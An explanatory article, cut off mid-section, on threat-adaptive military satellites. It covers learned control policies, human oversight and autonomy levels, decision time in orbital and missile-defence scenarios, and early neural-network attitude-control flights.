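# Military satellites that change their behaviour with the threat: learned control, verification and authority

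## What is a satellite that adapts to the threat?

A satellite that adapts to the threat is a military spacecraft that changes its behaviour with the danger it faces from an opponent. In peacetime it might follow its imaging schedule and transmit as usual. In a crisis it might transmit less and watch nearby satellites, and in a war it might fire its thrusters without waiting for permission. Operators on the ground can already command changes like these. Some military planners and companies want onboard software to make at least some of them, using neural networks (programs whose behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions) to steer the satellite. Parts of such a system have flown or run in simulators, but nobody has publicly shown a complete one in service.

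### Orbits, parts and threats

Most military satellites fly in one of two regions. Low Earth orbit reaches up to about 2,000 kilometres, and a satellite near the bottom of it circles the planet in about an hour and a half, so a ground station has it in view for only minutes at a time. A geostationary satellite sits about 35,786 kilometres above the equator, where one orbit takes as long as one turn of the Earth, so it stays over the same spot and a single antenna can communicate with it all day.

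Engineers divide a satellite into the payload, which is the camera, radar or radio relay it was launched to carry, and the bus, which supplies power, pointing, propulsion and communications. Baker and Phillips (2025) include both in onboard autonomy in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, a proposal sponsored by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). They say the push for automation arose because spacecraft are far from their controllers, their hardware cannot be repaired, and radio contact has delays and gaps.

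The Secure World Foundation's survey (2026) of counterspace capabilities, the means to disrupt or destroy satellites, covers 13 countries and five categories: electronic warfare, directed energy, cyber, direct-ascent and co-orbital. The United States, Russia and China have the most significant arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). Electronic warfare is mostly jamming, in which a transmitter floods a receiver with noise until the real signal disappears. Directed energy includes dazzling, in which a laser blinds a satellite's camera for as long as the beam stays on it. A cyber intrusion works through computers on the ground or aboard the satellite. All three can leave the satellite intact, and US officials report such reversible attacks daily or almost daily, according to Military Times. A direct-ascent weapon is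 a missile launched from the ground to destroy its target. Russia used one against its own spacecraft in 2021, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris, according to *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*.

A co-orbital threat is a spacecraft in a similar orbit that could approach and interfere with or damage another. The Space.com article *Drone warfare in space* reports that in May 2026 four Russian military satellites came close to ICEYE-X36, a commercial radar satellite that many observers believe supplies Ukraine with intelligence, and that in October one of the four reportedly passed within 500 metres of it. Harper (2026), in *Space Force chief*, identifies the Russian craft in the recent incident as Cosmos 2612. At close range a spacecraft could jam, blind or strike its neighbour, or make the owner use fuel to move it away, but it could also be there only to inspect it.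 The United States flies inspection satellites near geostationary orbit, so a close approach alone is little evidence of hostile intent.

### Safe mode and if-then rules

Spacecraft have changed their behaviour automatically for decades, but in response to faults rather than threats. The best-known example is safe mode, a minimal state in which a satellite protects its power supply and tries to regain contact with the ground. The craft typically turns its solar panels to the sun, shuts down the payload and listens for commands.

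Satellites often use simple written rules to switch between modes. Cancro (2010), in *APL Spacecraft Autonomy*, traces the method through three generations of spacecraft from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. On the solar observatory ACE, launched in 1997, each rule paired a condition on a sensor reading with a command. The software checked the rules at regular intervals and issued a command once its condition had held for a set number of checks. ACE had 64 rules, and CONTOUR, a comet probe launched in 2002, had 259. By then one rule could switch others on or off, so a single fault could trigger a set of responses suited to the spacecraft's state, which is a rudimentary form of mode switching.

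Rule-based autonomy software also became hard to check, even though a person could read it line by line. The Mercury probe MESSENGER had only 208 rules, but each combined about four times as many quantities as a CONTOUR rule, and Cancro estimates that the whole set was roughly 3.5 times as complex as CONTOUR's. Acceptance testing of the autonomy software on STEREO, a later solar mission, covered 66 requirements and took 12 months.

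Cancro also expected hostile actors to start causing some of the faults. He wanted spacecraft to detect such threats, report them and reconfigure themselves to continue the mission, and he thought fault recovery should count as part of satellite defence. The idea of satellites adapting to an opponent is therefore older than the neural networks now associated with it.

### What changes when the policy is learned

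Like a set of rules, a learned control policy maps what a spacecraft senses to what it does. It is a function π with *a* = π(*o*), where *o* stands for the observations and *a* for the action. Engineers train the policy rather than write it by hand, usually by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that earn more reward become more likely. AFRL's *STARS*, a fact sheet on a research programme in satellite control, compares the method to training a dog.

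*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes how a network was trained in the STARS simulator. The network receives the state of a satellite flying near another one and outputs a thrust or a rotation. The simulator calculates where the satellite goes next and gives a reward for progress on the task, such as docking or inspection. After a set of practice runs, the algorithm adjusts the network to earn more reward, and the cycle repeats.

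AFRL favours the method because traditional tools fail on problems with many variables and unknown dynamics. However, a network's decisions are harder to explain than a rule's. An engineer can look up the threshold that made an ACE rule fire, but a network contains only a large set of numerical weights. It may also behave badly under distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in training. The fact sheet describes AI as brittle, so STARS adds run time assurance, a separate monitor that changes or replaces commands that would break a set limit.

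The change in trigger, from a fault to an opponent, may matter more than the change in software. Unlike a failing battery, an opponent who has guessed the detection rule can stay just below the threshold, or cross it on purpose so that the satellite wastes fuel or stops transmitting. Sensors also cannot measure intent the way they measure a falling voltage. Safe mode, the usual response to a fault, is a poor defence against an attacker, because shutting down the payload stops the work the attacker wanted to stop.

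### Assessing, selecting, acting

An operating mode is a named setting that fixes the active policy, the limits that apply to it and the actions open to it. A satellite that changes modes with the threat needs three functions:

- Assessing the threat: turning observations, such as a neighbour's track or a burst of radio noise, into a judgement of what is happening.
- Selecting the mode: choosing the setting that this judgement calls for. The person, rule or model that chooses is the mode selector.
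- Acting under the selected policy: pointing, transmitting and manoeuvring within the limits of that mode.

The formula above then becomes *a* = π*ₘ*(*o*), where *m* is the mode. Most of the argument about authority is about who or what sets *m*.

A satellite system can use learned software at any of these points without using it at the others. In the STARS concept, engineers train networks before the mission, a human operator chooses among them and sets safety limits, and the chosen network flies the satellite. The programme studied hypothetical inspection and docking tasks, so it hardly dealt with assessing an opponent. Among the projects competing for US Space Force money, ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Weighs 8 AI Projects for Fight Tonight Funding* describes one that would help operators find patterns in orbital data and another that would recommend pairings of weapons and targets. Both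 would help people assess and plan, but neither would fly a satellite. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Adaptive and Intelligent Space (AIS)* (2025), a research topic, lists "predictive threat analytics and orchestrated response" among its desired technologies. This would link the assessment of a threat directly to the response.

The threat assessment and the policy also fail in different ways. If the assessment is wrong, an excellent policy will carry out the wrong behaviour very well. A correct alarm is little use if the policy then steers the satellite badly.

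### One satellite in peace, crisis and conflict

Suppose a navy operates a radar-imaging satellite called Petrel in low orbit. Petrel and its settings are invented to show what a mode could fix in advance.

| | Peace | Crisis | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Radar follows the imaging schedule | Some imaging time goes to watching nearby objects | Urgent images and self-protection come first |
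| Emissions | Regular transmissions to all its ground stations | Shorter transmissions to fewer stations | Silence except for essential messages |
| Manoeuvre limits | Operators approve every thruster firing | Small avoidance moves within a fuel allowance | Larger moves, still clear of other traffic |
| Permitted responses | Record and report | Passive protection; evasion within limits | The same with wider limits; interference only if a person approves |

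An unfamiliar spacecraft approaches Petrel. In the peace setting, the software records the approach and reports it at the next ground contact, and an operator decides whether to move the satellite. In the crisis setting, Petrel may shift its orbit slightly if the distance falls below a limit, and the operators learn of it afterwards. In the conflict setting, it may move earlier and further. The observation *o* is the same in all three settings, but the action differs because *m* differs.

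Every setting has drawbacks. When Petrel is silent, its own operators get no information from it either, and each avoidance move uses fuel and probably loses some images. A navy that left Petrel in its conflict setting through a long peace would wear out the satellite and alarm its neighbours, which is a practical reason to have more than one mode.

### Four kinds of response

Passive protection changes only the satellite itself. The satellite might close a shutter, change radio frequency or switch to a backup receiver. If the software does this by mistake, the owner loses some service and few others notice, so the main concern is reliability.

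Evasion harms nobody directly, but it puts the satellite on a new path among other people's satellites, and observers can mistake a burn away from one object for an approach to another. The technical problem is then collision avoidance, and the legal problem concerns duties to third parties. Militaries have begun to practise manoeuvres with real spacecraft. *US military practices orbital dogfighting in 1st-ever 'live fly' exercise in space* (Tingley, 2026) describes a first exercise by US Space Command in which satellites flew through simulated contested conditions.

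Interference acts on somebody else's system, for example by jamming it, and ideally causes no lasting damage. The operator has to be right about whose system it is and what it was doing. A weapon damages or destroys its target, so the operator cannot undo a mistake, and rules of engagement (orders on when, against what and on whose authority a force may act) apply in full.

Calling a system "defensive" does not show where it falls on this scale. According to *Drone warfare in space*, the British start-up Shield Space proposes swarms of up to 100 small satellites that would protect larger ones with lasers, microwaves or "kinetic standoff" techniques, even after controllers lose contact with the swarm. These methods fall under interference and weapons, although their purpose is defence. Bleddyn Bowen, who studies space policy at Durham University, told Space.com that the plan reminded him of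 Brilliant Pebbles, a late Cold War scheme for thousands of orbiting interceptors, and that Shield Space's plan would need many years of development and testing.

### How much a person decides

A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop can intervene as the system acts. Hobbs and colleagues designed STARS for a human on the loop. The supervisor sees the network's output and what the safety monitor let through, and can override both with scripted commands. This works as intended only while the supervisor has a link to the satellite and time to use it.

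Baker and Phillips offer a finer scale of six levels, on the model of the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | Software on board | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enters safe mode after an anomaly | Analyses and commands everything else |
| 1 | Reports its condition and surroundings | Still commands everything |
| 2 | Forecasts risks and drafts responses | Starts every action |
| 3 | Carries out its own responses to faults and risks; drafts mission plans | Approves mission plans |
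| 4 | Makes and carries out mission plans, then reports | Reviews decisions on a regular schedule |
| 5 | Sets its own mission parameters and plans | Checks occasionally |

Petrel's avoidance moves in a crisis would be Level 3. Its jamming, if it had any, would be Level 2 or below, because a person would have to start it. One satellite can therefore have different levels for different responses and modes, and a single level for the whole craft would hide the part that matters most to a commander or a lawyer. The levels also don't depend on how the software was made. Baker and Phillips stress that many autonomous functions don't need anything as complex as AI, so a Level 4 satellite could in principle run on hand-written rules.

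"Ground" in that table can mean a person or software. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) extends the scale to ground stations, and at Level 3 and above the ground software can act on some matters without human approval. A satellite that needs permission from such a station may therefore get it from another program. "Human in the loop" has to mean that a person gives the permission, whether the computers are in orbit or on the ground.

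### What is publicly known to exist

As of early November 2026, no government or company has publicly described an operational satellite that assesses a threat, selects a mode and then flies a learned policy for that mode. The closest flights did much less. In one, which AFRL (2026) announced in July, a neural network steered the orientation of a small satellite. In the other, described in SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026), commercial autonomy software managed imaging, pointing and spacecraft health, with no reported response to an opponent. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, proposes that onboard AI agents manage encounters with other spacecraft, and recommends that policymakers define the limits of that autonomy. Shield Space plans its first demonstration for late 2027, in which two small craft would close from 100 kilometres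 to 100 metres in stages of increasing autonomy.

Because of military secrecy, the absence of a public example is only limited evidence that no such satellite exists. In a September 2026 speech, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink disclosed that the United States already had weapons in orbit (U.S. Space Force, *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons*, 2026). Harper reports that General Douglas Schiess, the head of the Space Force, declined to say what kind of weapons they are when asked in November.

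## Is there time for a person to decide?

The main argument for letting a satellite act without permission is speed. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* imagines a US early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit that detects another spacecraft closing fast and has "mere seconds" to evade it or defend itself. An operator would have to see the threat, work out the geometry, get approval and send a command. The article argues that this takes far too long, in large part because of a "massive light-time delay" between the satellite and the ground. It concludes that autonomy in space is a physical necessity and proposes rules for who should hold the authority.

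The light delay is tiny. A radio signal travels 299,792 kilometres in a second, so it takes about 0.12 seconds to reach geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres up. The round trip takes about 0.24 seconds, less time than an operator needs to read one line on a screen.

The "mere seconds" don't support the argument much either. A thruster that changes a satellite's speed by 1 metre per second moves it about 10 metres in ten seconds. If the warning were that short, the satellite would probably be hit whether a person or a program gave the order. Software could still close a shutter or switch a receiver at once, but those are different responses from evasion.

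The article's argument about jamming is stronger, because jamming can cut the link altogether. The delays that could rule out a human decision are gaps in contact, jammed links and the time people take to understand and approve.

### Where the time goes

Petrel, the invented radar satellite, orbits every 95 minutes at a height of about 520 kilometres. Simple geometry limits a ground station to about 12 minutes of contact per orbit, and only when Petrel passes directly overhead. The same station then has to wait at least 83 minutes for the next contact. The Earth also turns almost 24 degrees during each orbit, so for part of the day Petrel doesn't come within the station's range at all. These gaps make the case for onboard decisions stronger in low orbit than in geostationary orbit, where contact is continuous, even though a signal takes only about two thousandths of a second to reach Petrel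 and longer to reach a geostationary satellite.

An owner can shorten these gaps with more stations or with relay satellites. SpaceX is building a relay network in low orbit for the US military, the Space Data Network Backbone, and the Space Force has chosen Viasat to run its operations centre under a contract worth up to $450 million. Defense Daily's *Viasat Receives Up to $450 Million Contract for SDN-B Mission Operations Center* puts the first order at $115 million. The centre should be able to reroute data automatically when an opponent jams one path, according to UA.News' *US Space Force awards Viasat up to $450m Golden Dome contract*. If the network works, some satellites that now need autonomy because they are out of contact will need less of it, but they will depend on a relay network that an opponent has good reason to attack.

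The opponent chooses how long jamming lasts, though the satellite's orbit can limit it. A ground jammer targeting Petrel's receiver has the same horizon as a ground station, so it can reach the satellite for at most 12 minutes at a time, although those may be the minutes when Petrel is in contact with the ground. A jammer can reach a geostationary satellite all day.

The time a person needs to decide is the hardest part to estimate. The Space Review gives no figure for it, and the best public estimates come from missile defence and cover only the steps before any deliberation. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026), a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, cites a 2003 study by the American Physical Society. The study allowed 30 to 45 seconds for a missile to climb high enough for satellites to see it above the clouds, and another 15 to 20 seconds to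 characterise it and find its direction, for a total of 45 to 65 seconds. Approval adds more time, and how much depends on the organisation. A duty officer with authority to move a satellite can answer sooner than a general who has to be found and briefed.

### How much warning an attack gives

Reesman and Wilson (2020), writing for the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser to the US government, explain why fights between satellites would mostly be slow. A satellite's speed is tied to its altitude, so to catch another satellite on the same orbit it has to move to a higher or lower orbit, wait until the gap has closed, and burn again to return. In low orbit, an attacker starting on the opposite side of the Earth from its target needs at least 4 hours if it goes up, and about 18 if it goes down, because a faster descent would take it into the atmosphere. In geostationary orbit the same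 manoeuvre can take several days even with large burns, which other operators would notice.

The table compares these times with those for the other threats. The missile burn times come from Lair and colleagues, and the row for a nearby spacecraft is a simple calculation from distance and closing speed.

| Event | Warning before harm | What uses up the warning | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
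| Laser or jammer | Almost none once it is switched on | Nothing; the beam travels at the speed of light | None before the first effect |
| Ballistic missile, as the target of a space-based interceptor | 100 to 264 seconds of burn | Detection and tracking, then the interceptor's flight | Seconds at best |
| Ground-launched missile against low orbit | Can be under 10 minutes | Detection, finding the likely target, sending a command, moving | A few minutes with a working link |
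| Ground-launched missile against geostationary orbit | Can be under 5 hours | The same steps | Probably hours |
| Spacecraft catching up from far away in low orbit | 4 hours at the very least, usually days | Tracking and waiting for ground contact | Hours to days |
| Spacecraft changing position in geostationary orbit | Days to weeks | Tracking and analysis | Days |
| Spacecraft already nearby in a matching orbit | Minutes to hours | Judging what it is about to do | Little, unless operators decided earlier |

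US warning satellites often detect a ground-launched missile within seconds of ignition, according to Military Times, and The Aerospace Corporation's *Kinetic Physical Attack* adds that the launch usually makes the attacker easy to identify. But the whole ten-minute flight could fit into one of Petrel's gaps in contact. Petrel might then have only its own sensors to detect the missile, if they can detect it at all.

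The last row best supports The Space Review's scenario. An attacker can spend weeks matching its target's orbit, then wait at a distance that looks safe, such as 100 kilometres. A small burn is then enough to put it on a collision course. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a spacecraft arrives in 83 minutes from 50 kilometres away and in under two minutes from one kilometre away. Reesman and Wilson describe another exception, in which two orbits cross and the attacker times its arrival at the crossing. The attacker doesn't need to match its target's orbit, and its approach can look like a harmless pass until impact.

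In both cases the owner may have had days to see the other craft and no good reason to act. About five months passed between the Russian satellites' approach to ICEYE-X36 and the closer pass reported in October. ICEYE-X36's operators had plenty of time but lacked evidence of intent, which faster software would not provide.

### What waiting costs

Waiting for a person also has a price in fuel, and for a satellite in low orbit the standard equations of relative motion give it to a good approximation. Take the position Petrel would have had without any manoeuvre as the origin. Let *x* be its distance above that point, *y* its distance ahead along the track and *z* its distance to the side. Primes stand for rates of change, and *n* is 2π divided by the orbital period. For a circular orbit, small distances and an engine that is off, the equations are:

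*x*″ − 2*ny*′ − 3*n*²*x* = 0

*y*″ + 2*nx*′ = 0

*z*″ + *n*²*z* = 0

Engineers call them the Clohessy–Wiltshire or Hill equations. If Petrel fires its thruster briefly and gains a speed *v* along its track, the solution after a time *t* is:

*x* = (2*v*/*n*)(1 − cos *nt*)

*y* = (4*v*/*n*) sin *nt* − 3*vt*

The sine and cosine terms repeat with every orbit, but the term −3*vt* keeps growing. The minus sign means that a forward push eventually puts the satellite behind where it would have been, because the extra speed lifts it into a larger orbit that takes longer to complete. Ten minutes after a push of 1 metre per second in a 95-minute orbit, Petrel is about 430 metres ahead and 380 metres higher, roughly 0.6 kilometres from where it would have been. After a full orbit, it is back at its old height and about 17 kilometres behind.

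Now suppose that Petrel's operators want it to be 5 kilometres from its predicted position when an unfamiliar spacecraft passes.

| Time between the burn and the pass | Distance gained from 1 m/s | Push needed for 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.06 km | 83 m/s |
| 10 minutes | 0.57 km | 8.7 m/s |
| Half an orbit | 9.3 km | 0.54 m/s |
| One orbit | 17.1 km | 0.29 m/s |

Moving ten minutes before the pass takes about 30 times as much fuel as moving one orbit before it. Moving one minute before would use most of the fuel of a shoebox-sized satellite, which according to Reesman and Wilson can change its speed by at most 100 metres per second over its whole life. Few satellites have an engine powerful enough to move them that quickly. Returning to the original place on the orbit takes more fuel.

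Early warning can therefore give a person time to decide. If a tracking network predicts the pass two orbits ahead, the operators can take an orbit and a half for analysis and approval and still move Petrel with a velocity change of about half a metre per second. Moving one orbit early uses less fuel overall than waiting until ten minutes before the pass, even if only one alarm in 20 is real. This comparison leaves out the lost images and any false alarms that an opponent causes on purpose.

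This calculation assumes that the other craft stays on its course. An attacker that can manoeuvre may see an early move and follow, and Reesman and Wilson note that an orbital weapon can pursue its target more easily than a fast missile can. One small early burn may not be enough against such an attacker, and the owner may have to decide again with less time left.

### Moving before there is a threat

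US doctrine has started to treat manoeuvre as a normal part of military space operations. According to Military Times, *Space Warfighting*, a framework the Space Force issued in April 2025, describes space as a contested domain and openly covers both offensive and defensive operations. In April 2026 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said that Chinese work on refuelling in orbit had made a strategy for manoeuvre warfare more urgent, and that satellites must not be predictable (Defense Daily, *U.S. Space Command Chief Outlines Need For Maneuver Warfare Strategy*, 2026).

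Moving a satellite unpredictably may reduce the need for emergency decisions. An attacker that spends weeks lining up an approach relies on forecasts of the target's position, and irregular moves would make those forecasts unreliable. Operators could approve a schedule of such moves a month ahead, after checking every burn against other traffic, and the satellite would only have to carry it out. Fuel is the obstacle, so refuelling matters to the strategy. The Space Force planned four demonstrations of satellite servicing for 2026.

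The Space Force's main doctrine document, from April 2025, defines orbital warfare but doesn't set out when a spacecraft may act on its own authority. The Space Review criticises this omission.

### When the window is a few minutes

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would include satellites that ram ballistic missiles while their engines are still burning. This period, the boost phase, lasts three to five minutes, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Afterwards the missile is harder to see and can release its warheads and decoys.

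Here a second of thought has a measurable price. Lair and colleagues define the release time as the interval between the missile's launch and the moment the interceptor starts its own burn. It covers detection, tracking, communication and the decision. The distance an interceptor can cover is its speed multiplied by whatever remains of the missile's burn, and the area it can defend grows with the square of that distance. The longer the decision takes, the smaller the area, and the more satellites the defender needs to have one within reach. Their estimates for an interceptor that adds 4 kilometres per second are:

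| Release time | Four North Korean mobile missiles, 100-second burn | 110 Chinese silo missiles, 190-second burn | 34 Russian Sarmat missiles, 245-second burn plus 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 3,830 | 22,985 | 2,420 |
| 30 seconds | 5,646 | 27,319 | 2,646 |
| 45 seconds | 9,141 | 33,007 | 2,906 |

The extra 100 seconds in the Russian case allow interceptors to strike after the engines stop, while the missile is still releasing warheads. In the North Korean case, which uses a hypothetical fast-burning missile, adding 30 seconds for the decision requires 5,311 more satellites and raises the initial cost by about $23 billion, even with a very optimistic price for each interceptor. In the Russian case, the same 30 seconds increase the number of satellites by only a fifth. All these figures are based on one interceptor per missile, with no spare if it misses.

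A defender who wants fewer satellites is thus under pressure to remove the person from the decision. With a release time of 15 seconds, Lair and colleagues write, there would be "functionally no decision time", and the system might attack a peaceful space launch or a research rocket. Their modelling suggests that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumed a release time of about that length when it estimated that 7,800 satellites could engage ten missiles. CBO estimates that the whole shield would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with the interceptor layer making up about 70 percent of acquisition costs. Opponents can shorten the decision time further by building faster-burning missiles. An opinion piece in Defense One (2026) predicts that Russia, China and North Korea will work on such missiles if the United States deploys a system of this kind.

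These interceptors are still in development. In April 2026, the Space Force announced contracts worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies. *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026) reports that flight demonstrations are planned for 2027, and *US Space Force wants space-based missile interceptors for Golden Dome* gives 2028 as the target for having interceptors ready. On 30 November, CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* said that, after the first milestone, officials had dropped SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems from the group writing the control software. SpaceX is still competing to build the hardware. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has told Congress that he won't produce the interceptors if they are unaffordable or can't be scaled up (DefenseScoop,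 2026).

### Which decisions can wait for a person?

Giving authority in advance is easy to confuse with delegating it. When authority is given in advance, a person decides that a specific, measurable event will trigger a specific response, and the software only checks for the event. Under delegation, the software also judges what is happening or chooses among responses.

Passive protection against lasers and jammers has to be immediate, but people can authorise it in advance because a sensor can measure the light or noise directly. A written rule like those on older spacecraft is usually enough. Advance authority can also cover many gaps in contact. If operators know that another spacecraft will come near Petrel while Petrel is out of contact, they can send commands for a burn beforehand, with the conditions for carrying it out or cancelling it.

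Delegating the decision to software is reasonable when a threat appears while Petrel cannot be reached, such as a missile launched during a gap in contact or a nearby satellite that starts to close in after a jammer has cut the link. The software would have to judge the danger and choose a manoeuvre within limits that people had set. Boost-phase interception also needs delegation, at least for identifying the missile and assigning an interceptor. People could still decide whether the system may fire at all, for example by enabling it only in a crisis, but they would give that approval hours or days ahead and would not approve each shot.

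Most approaches by other spacecraft leave time for a person to decide how to respond, provided that tracking is good and someone with the authority to answer is on duty. An approach takes hours or days, which also leaves time to decide whether to jam or attack the spacecraft in return. Speed is therefore a weak reason to delegate these decisions to the satellite. A satellite that needs a reply within seconds could usually have moved away some hours earlier using little fuel.

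## What have learned controllers done so far?

Neural networks have rotated two small satellites in orbit. Researchers have trained other networks to evade pursuers in simulated games, but no publicly known flight has tested evasion.

### The Würzburg flight

The University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin built InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that has orbited at about 520 kilometres since January 2025. It turns using three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel one way, the satellite rotates the other way. A proportional-derivative (PD) formula normally controls the wheels, pushing harder the further the satellite is from its target direction and braking harder the faster it is turning. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) replaced this formula with a neural network for experiments of up to 15 minutes.

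The network receives 39 numbers once a second, including the pointing error, the rotation rate, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field, both now and a second ago. It returns three torques, one for each wheel. The network is tiny by current standards, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons in a file of about 105 kilobytes. A 40-megahertz chip runs it in 38 milliseconds. InnoCube can store several such files and load one on command, which will matter for switching between modes.

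All the training took place in a simulator. If θ is the angle between where the satellite points and where it should point, the training program measures the error as *e* = 1 − |cos(θ/2)|, which is zero on target. The reward for each second depends mainly on what *e* has just done:

| Error during that second | Reward before penalties |
|---|---|
| Below 0.000038, or about 1 degree | 1 to 21, highest when the satellite is on target and still |
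| Larger, but shrinking | 0 to 1, higher near the target |
| Growing, but more slowly than a second ago | About −1 to −0.9 |
| Growing at least as fast as a second ago | −2 to −1 |

The program then subtracts penalties for fast rotation, especially above 10 degrees per second, and for abrupt changes in command. Without the second penalty, the network might have learned to drive the wheels back and forth at full power. The last round of training alone ran for a billion one-second steps, or almost 32 years of simulated flight.

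No simulator matches a real satellite exactly, so the team varied the simulated one from run to run to give the network a better chance of working on the real one. For example, they changed the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 percent on each axis and added sensor noise 20 percent stronger than they had measured in a vacuum chamber.

The first test in orbit took place on 30 October 2025, during a single pass over the ground station. An early version of the network brought InnoCube to within 1 degree of its target on all three axes in 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining 276 seconds of data. Operators had tightened the safety limits before the test, so the wheels could apply only about 15 percent of the torque the network had used in training.

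The real wheels also had faults that the simulator did not model. After being switched on, each wheel was unresponsive for a random time of up to about 20 seconds. At low speeds, a wheel sometimes failed to respond to commands for several seconds, and its speed reading could jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute without a physical cause. Djebko and colleagues chose not to add these faults to the simulator and retrain the network, because they wanted to see whether it could cope with the distribution shift unaided. It could, but seven turns that took 34 seconds on average in the simulator took 66 seconds in orbit.

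In December the team ran the retrained network and the PD controller through the same two lists of turns. A turn counted as settled once the error stayed below 1 degree on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

| Test in orbit | Network | PD controller | Limit at which the PD controller settled every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, six of them identical | Settled 7 of 7, in 44 to 96 seconds | Settled 3 of 7, in 66 to 74 seconds | 1.8 degrees |
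| Six different turns | Settled 6 of 6, in 52 to 124 seconds | Settled 2 of 6, in 78 and 134 seconds | 2.0 degrees |

The InnoCube results do not show that learning beats classical control. Engineers had tuned the PD controller for the satellite's original tasks, the most demanding of which needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees. A more carefully tuned one might well have matched the network. Djebko and colleagues call the comparison a reference and note that the PD controller moved the satellite more smoothly. InnoCube also has no star camera, so the team measured every turn with gyroscopes alone, relative to a starting direction they had declared rather than measured. The data therefore show how well each controller reached a direction relative to that start, but not how accurately InnoCube pointed at a real target.

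The flight is still useful evidence because a policy trained only in simulation kept control of a real satellite despite unfamiliar hardware faults. But wheels that stick at random are much easier to handle than an opponent who looks for the worst moment to interfere.

### The US military flight

The flight that AFRL announced on 28 July 2026 used a CubeSat, a small satellite assembled from standard ten-centimetre units. Engineers trained the neural network by reinforcement learning, tested it in simulation and in the laboratory, and then uploaded it to the satellite by radio. The network controlled only the satellite's orientation. The demonstration took no more than one orbit, roughly an hour and a half, and nobody intervened.

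AFRL says the network steered precisely to its objective and avoided hazardous conditions, but it doesn't report the size of the turns, the pointing accuracy, what the hazards were or any comparison with another controller. The Würzburg team published its telemetry, so outsiders can check that experiment in a way they can't check this one.

The flight also carried two protective systems that the Würzburg satellite lacked: a watchdog, which detects when a network is nearing conditions it hasn't been verified for, and run time assurance. Both ran in "shadow mode", receiving live data and working out how they would have responded while the network kept control. This is a sensible way to test a monitor, because a false alarm does no harm and engineers can compare the monitor's decisions with what the satellite did. But it doesn't show whether the handover to a backup works in orbit.

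InnoCube's simpler protection, a separate program called the Safety Cage, did have the authority to switch off the network if, for example, the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second. It never had to, so neither flight has shown a monitor taking over from a failing network, which is the event that would matter most on a military satellite.

### A day of automatic scheduling

Shield AI (2026), a US defence company, reported another test on 24 August. Its autonomy software, Hivemind, had previously flown aircraft, but this time it ran aboard a NOVI Space satellite. That satellite led a group of six, of which the other five were simulated. Hivemind divided imaging tasks among the satellites while keeping them charged and correctly pointed.

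SAFE, a program from the software company Sedaro, checked Hivemind's decisions by using an onboard model of the spacecraft to predict what a command would do before the satellite carried it out. Over 24 hours, the real satellite executed 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and SAFE had approved, or about one every eight minutes. The announcement does not include the number of commands SAFE rejected, so it is hard to tell how much the check contributed. In a separate experiment without Hivemind, Sedaro's software raised the rate at which the satellite started contacts through the Iridium communications network by 8 percentage points.

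Shield AI calls Hivemind an "AI pilot" but doesn't say whether the version in orbit contained a learned policy. Conventional planning software can also balance taking images against saving battery charge, so the test is weak evidence about learned control. It is good evidence that software can manage a satellite's daily operations while a second program checks it, and that operators can add such software to a satellite whose designers hadn't planned for it.

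### Which flight was first?

Djebko and colleagues claim the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based attitude (orientation) controller. They give an exact date for the test, nine months before AFRL announced its own demonstration. AFRL gives no flight date beyond saying that the demonstration was recent, and it doesn't claim to be first. It describes its flight as a shift from AI that manages sensors to AI that commands a spacecraft's orientation, but InnoCube had almost certainly made that shift already.

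Earlier projects came close to giving a neural network full control of a spacecraft's attitude in space. HOPAS, an experiment for the European Space Agency's OPS-SAT satellite, was meant to let a network adjust a classical controller's commands, but Djebko and colleagues say that full control by the network was tested only in simulation and on the ground. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (El Hariry, Cini and colleagues, 2025) describes ten networks trained for ArgoMoon, a small deep-space craft due for launch in 2022, with one for normal conditions and nine for the failure of a wheel. The team ran them on the same type of computer as the spacecraft's, connected to a simulator. They also planned a test in space, but the paper reports only the bench results.

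Djebko and colleagues qualify their claim with "to our knowledge", and they discuss no Chinese flight programme. A military laboratory, or a Chinese team publishing only in Chinese, could have flown a similar controller earlier without appearing in their survey. The claim is most safely read as covering only openly published flights in the literature they knew.

Shield AI claims only that Hivemind had never flown in orbit before, which is narrower and easier to accept. SAFE had already flown in orbit. Sedaro announced a demonstration on a NOVI satellite during an earlier phase of the same US government programme.

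### Capture the flag with satellites

A satellite can't evade a pursuer just by rotating. The evidence for learned evasion comes from simulations, and two papers by the same pair of researchers show how much its performance depends on the opponent.

In *Satellite Chasers*, Mehlman and Falco (2024) modelled a fight at very close range as a game of capture the flag. One satellite, the mouse, has to reach a point about 40 metres away and come back. Two others, the cats, try to ram it or block its path. The simulator moves all three using the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations with an added term for thrust. The mouse can push with at most 0.15 newtons on each axis, about the weight of three sheets of office paper.

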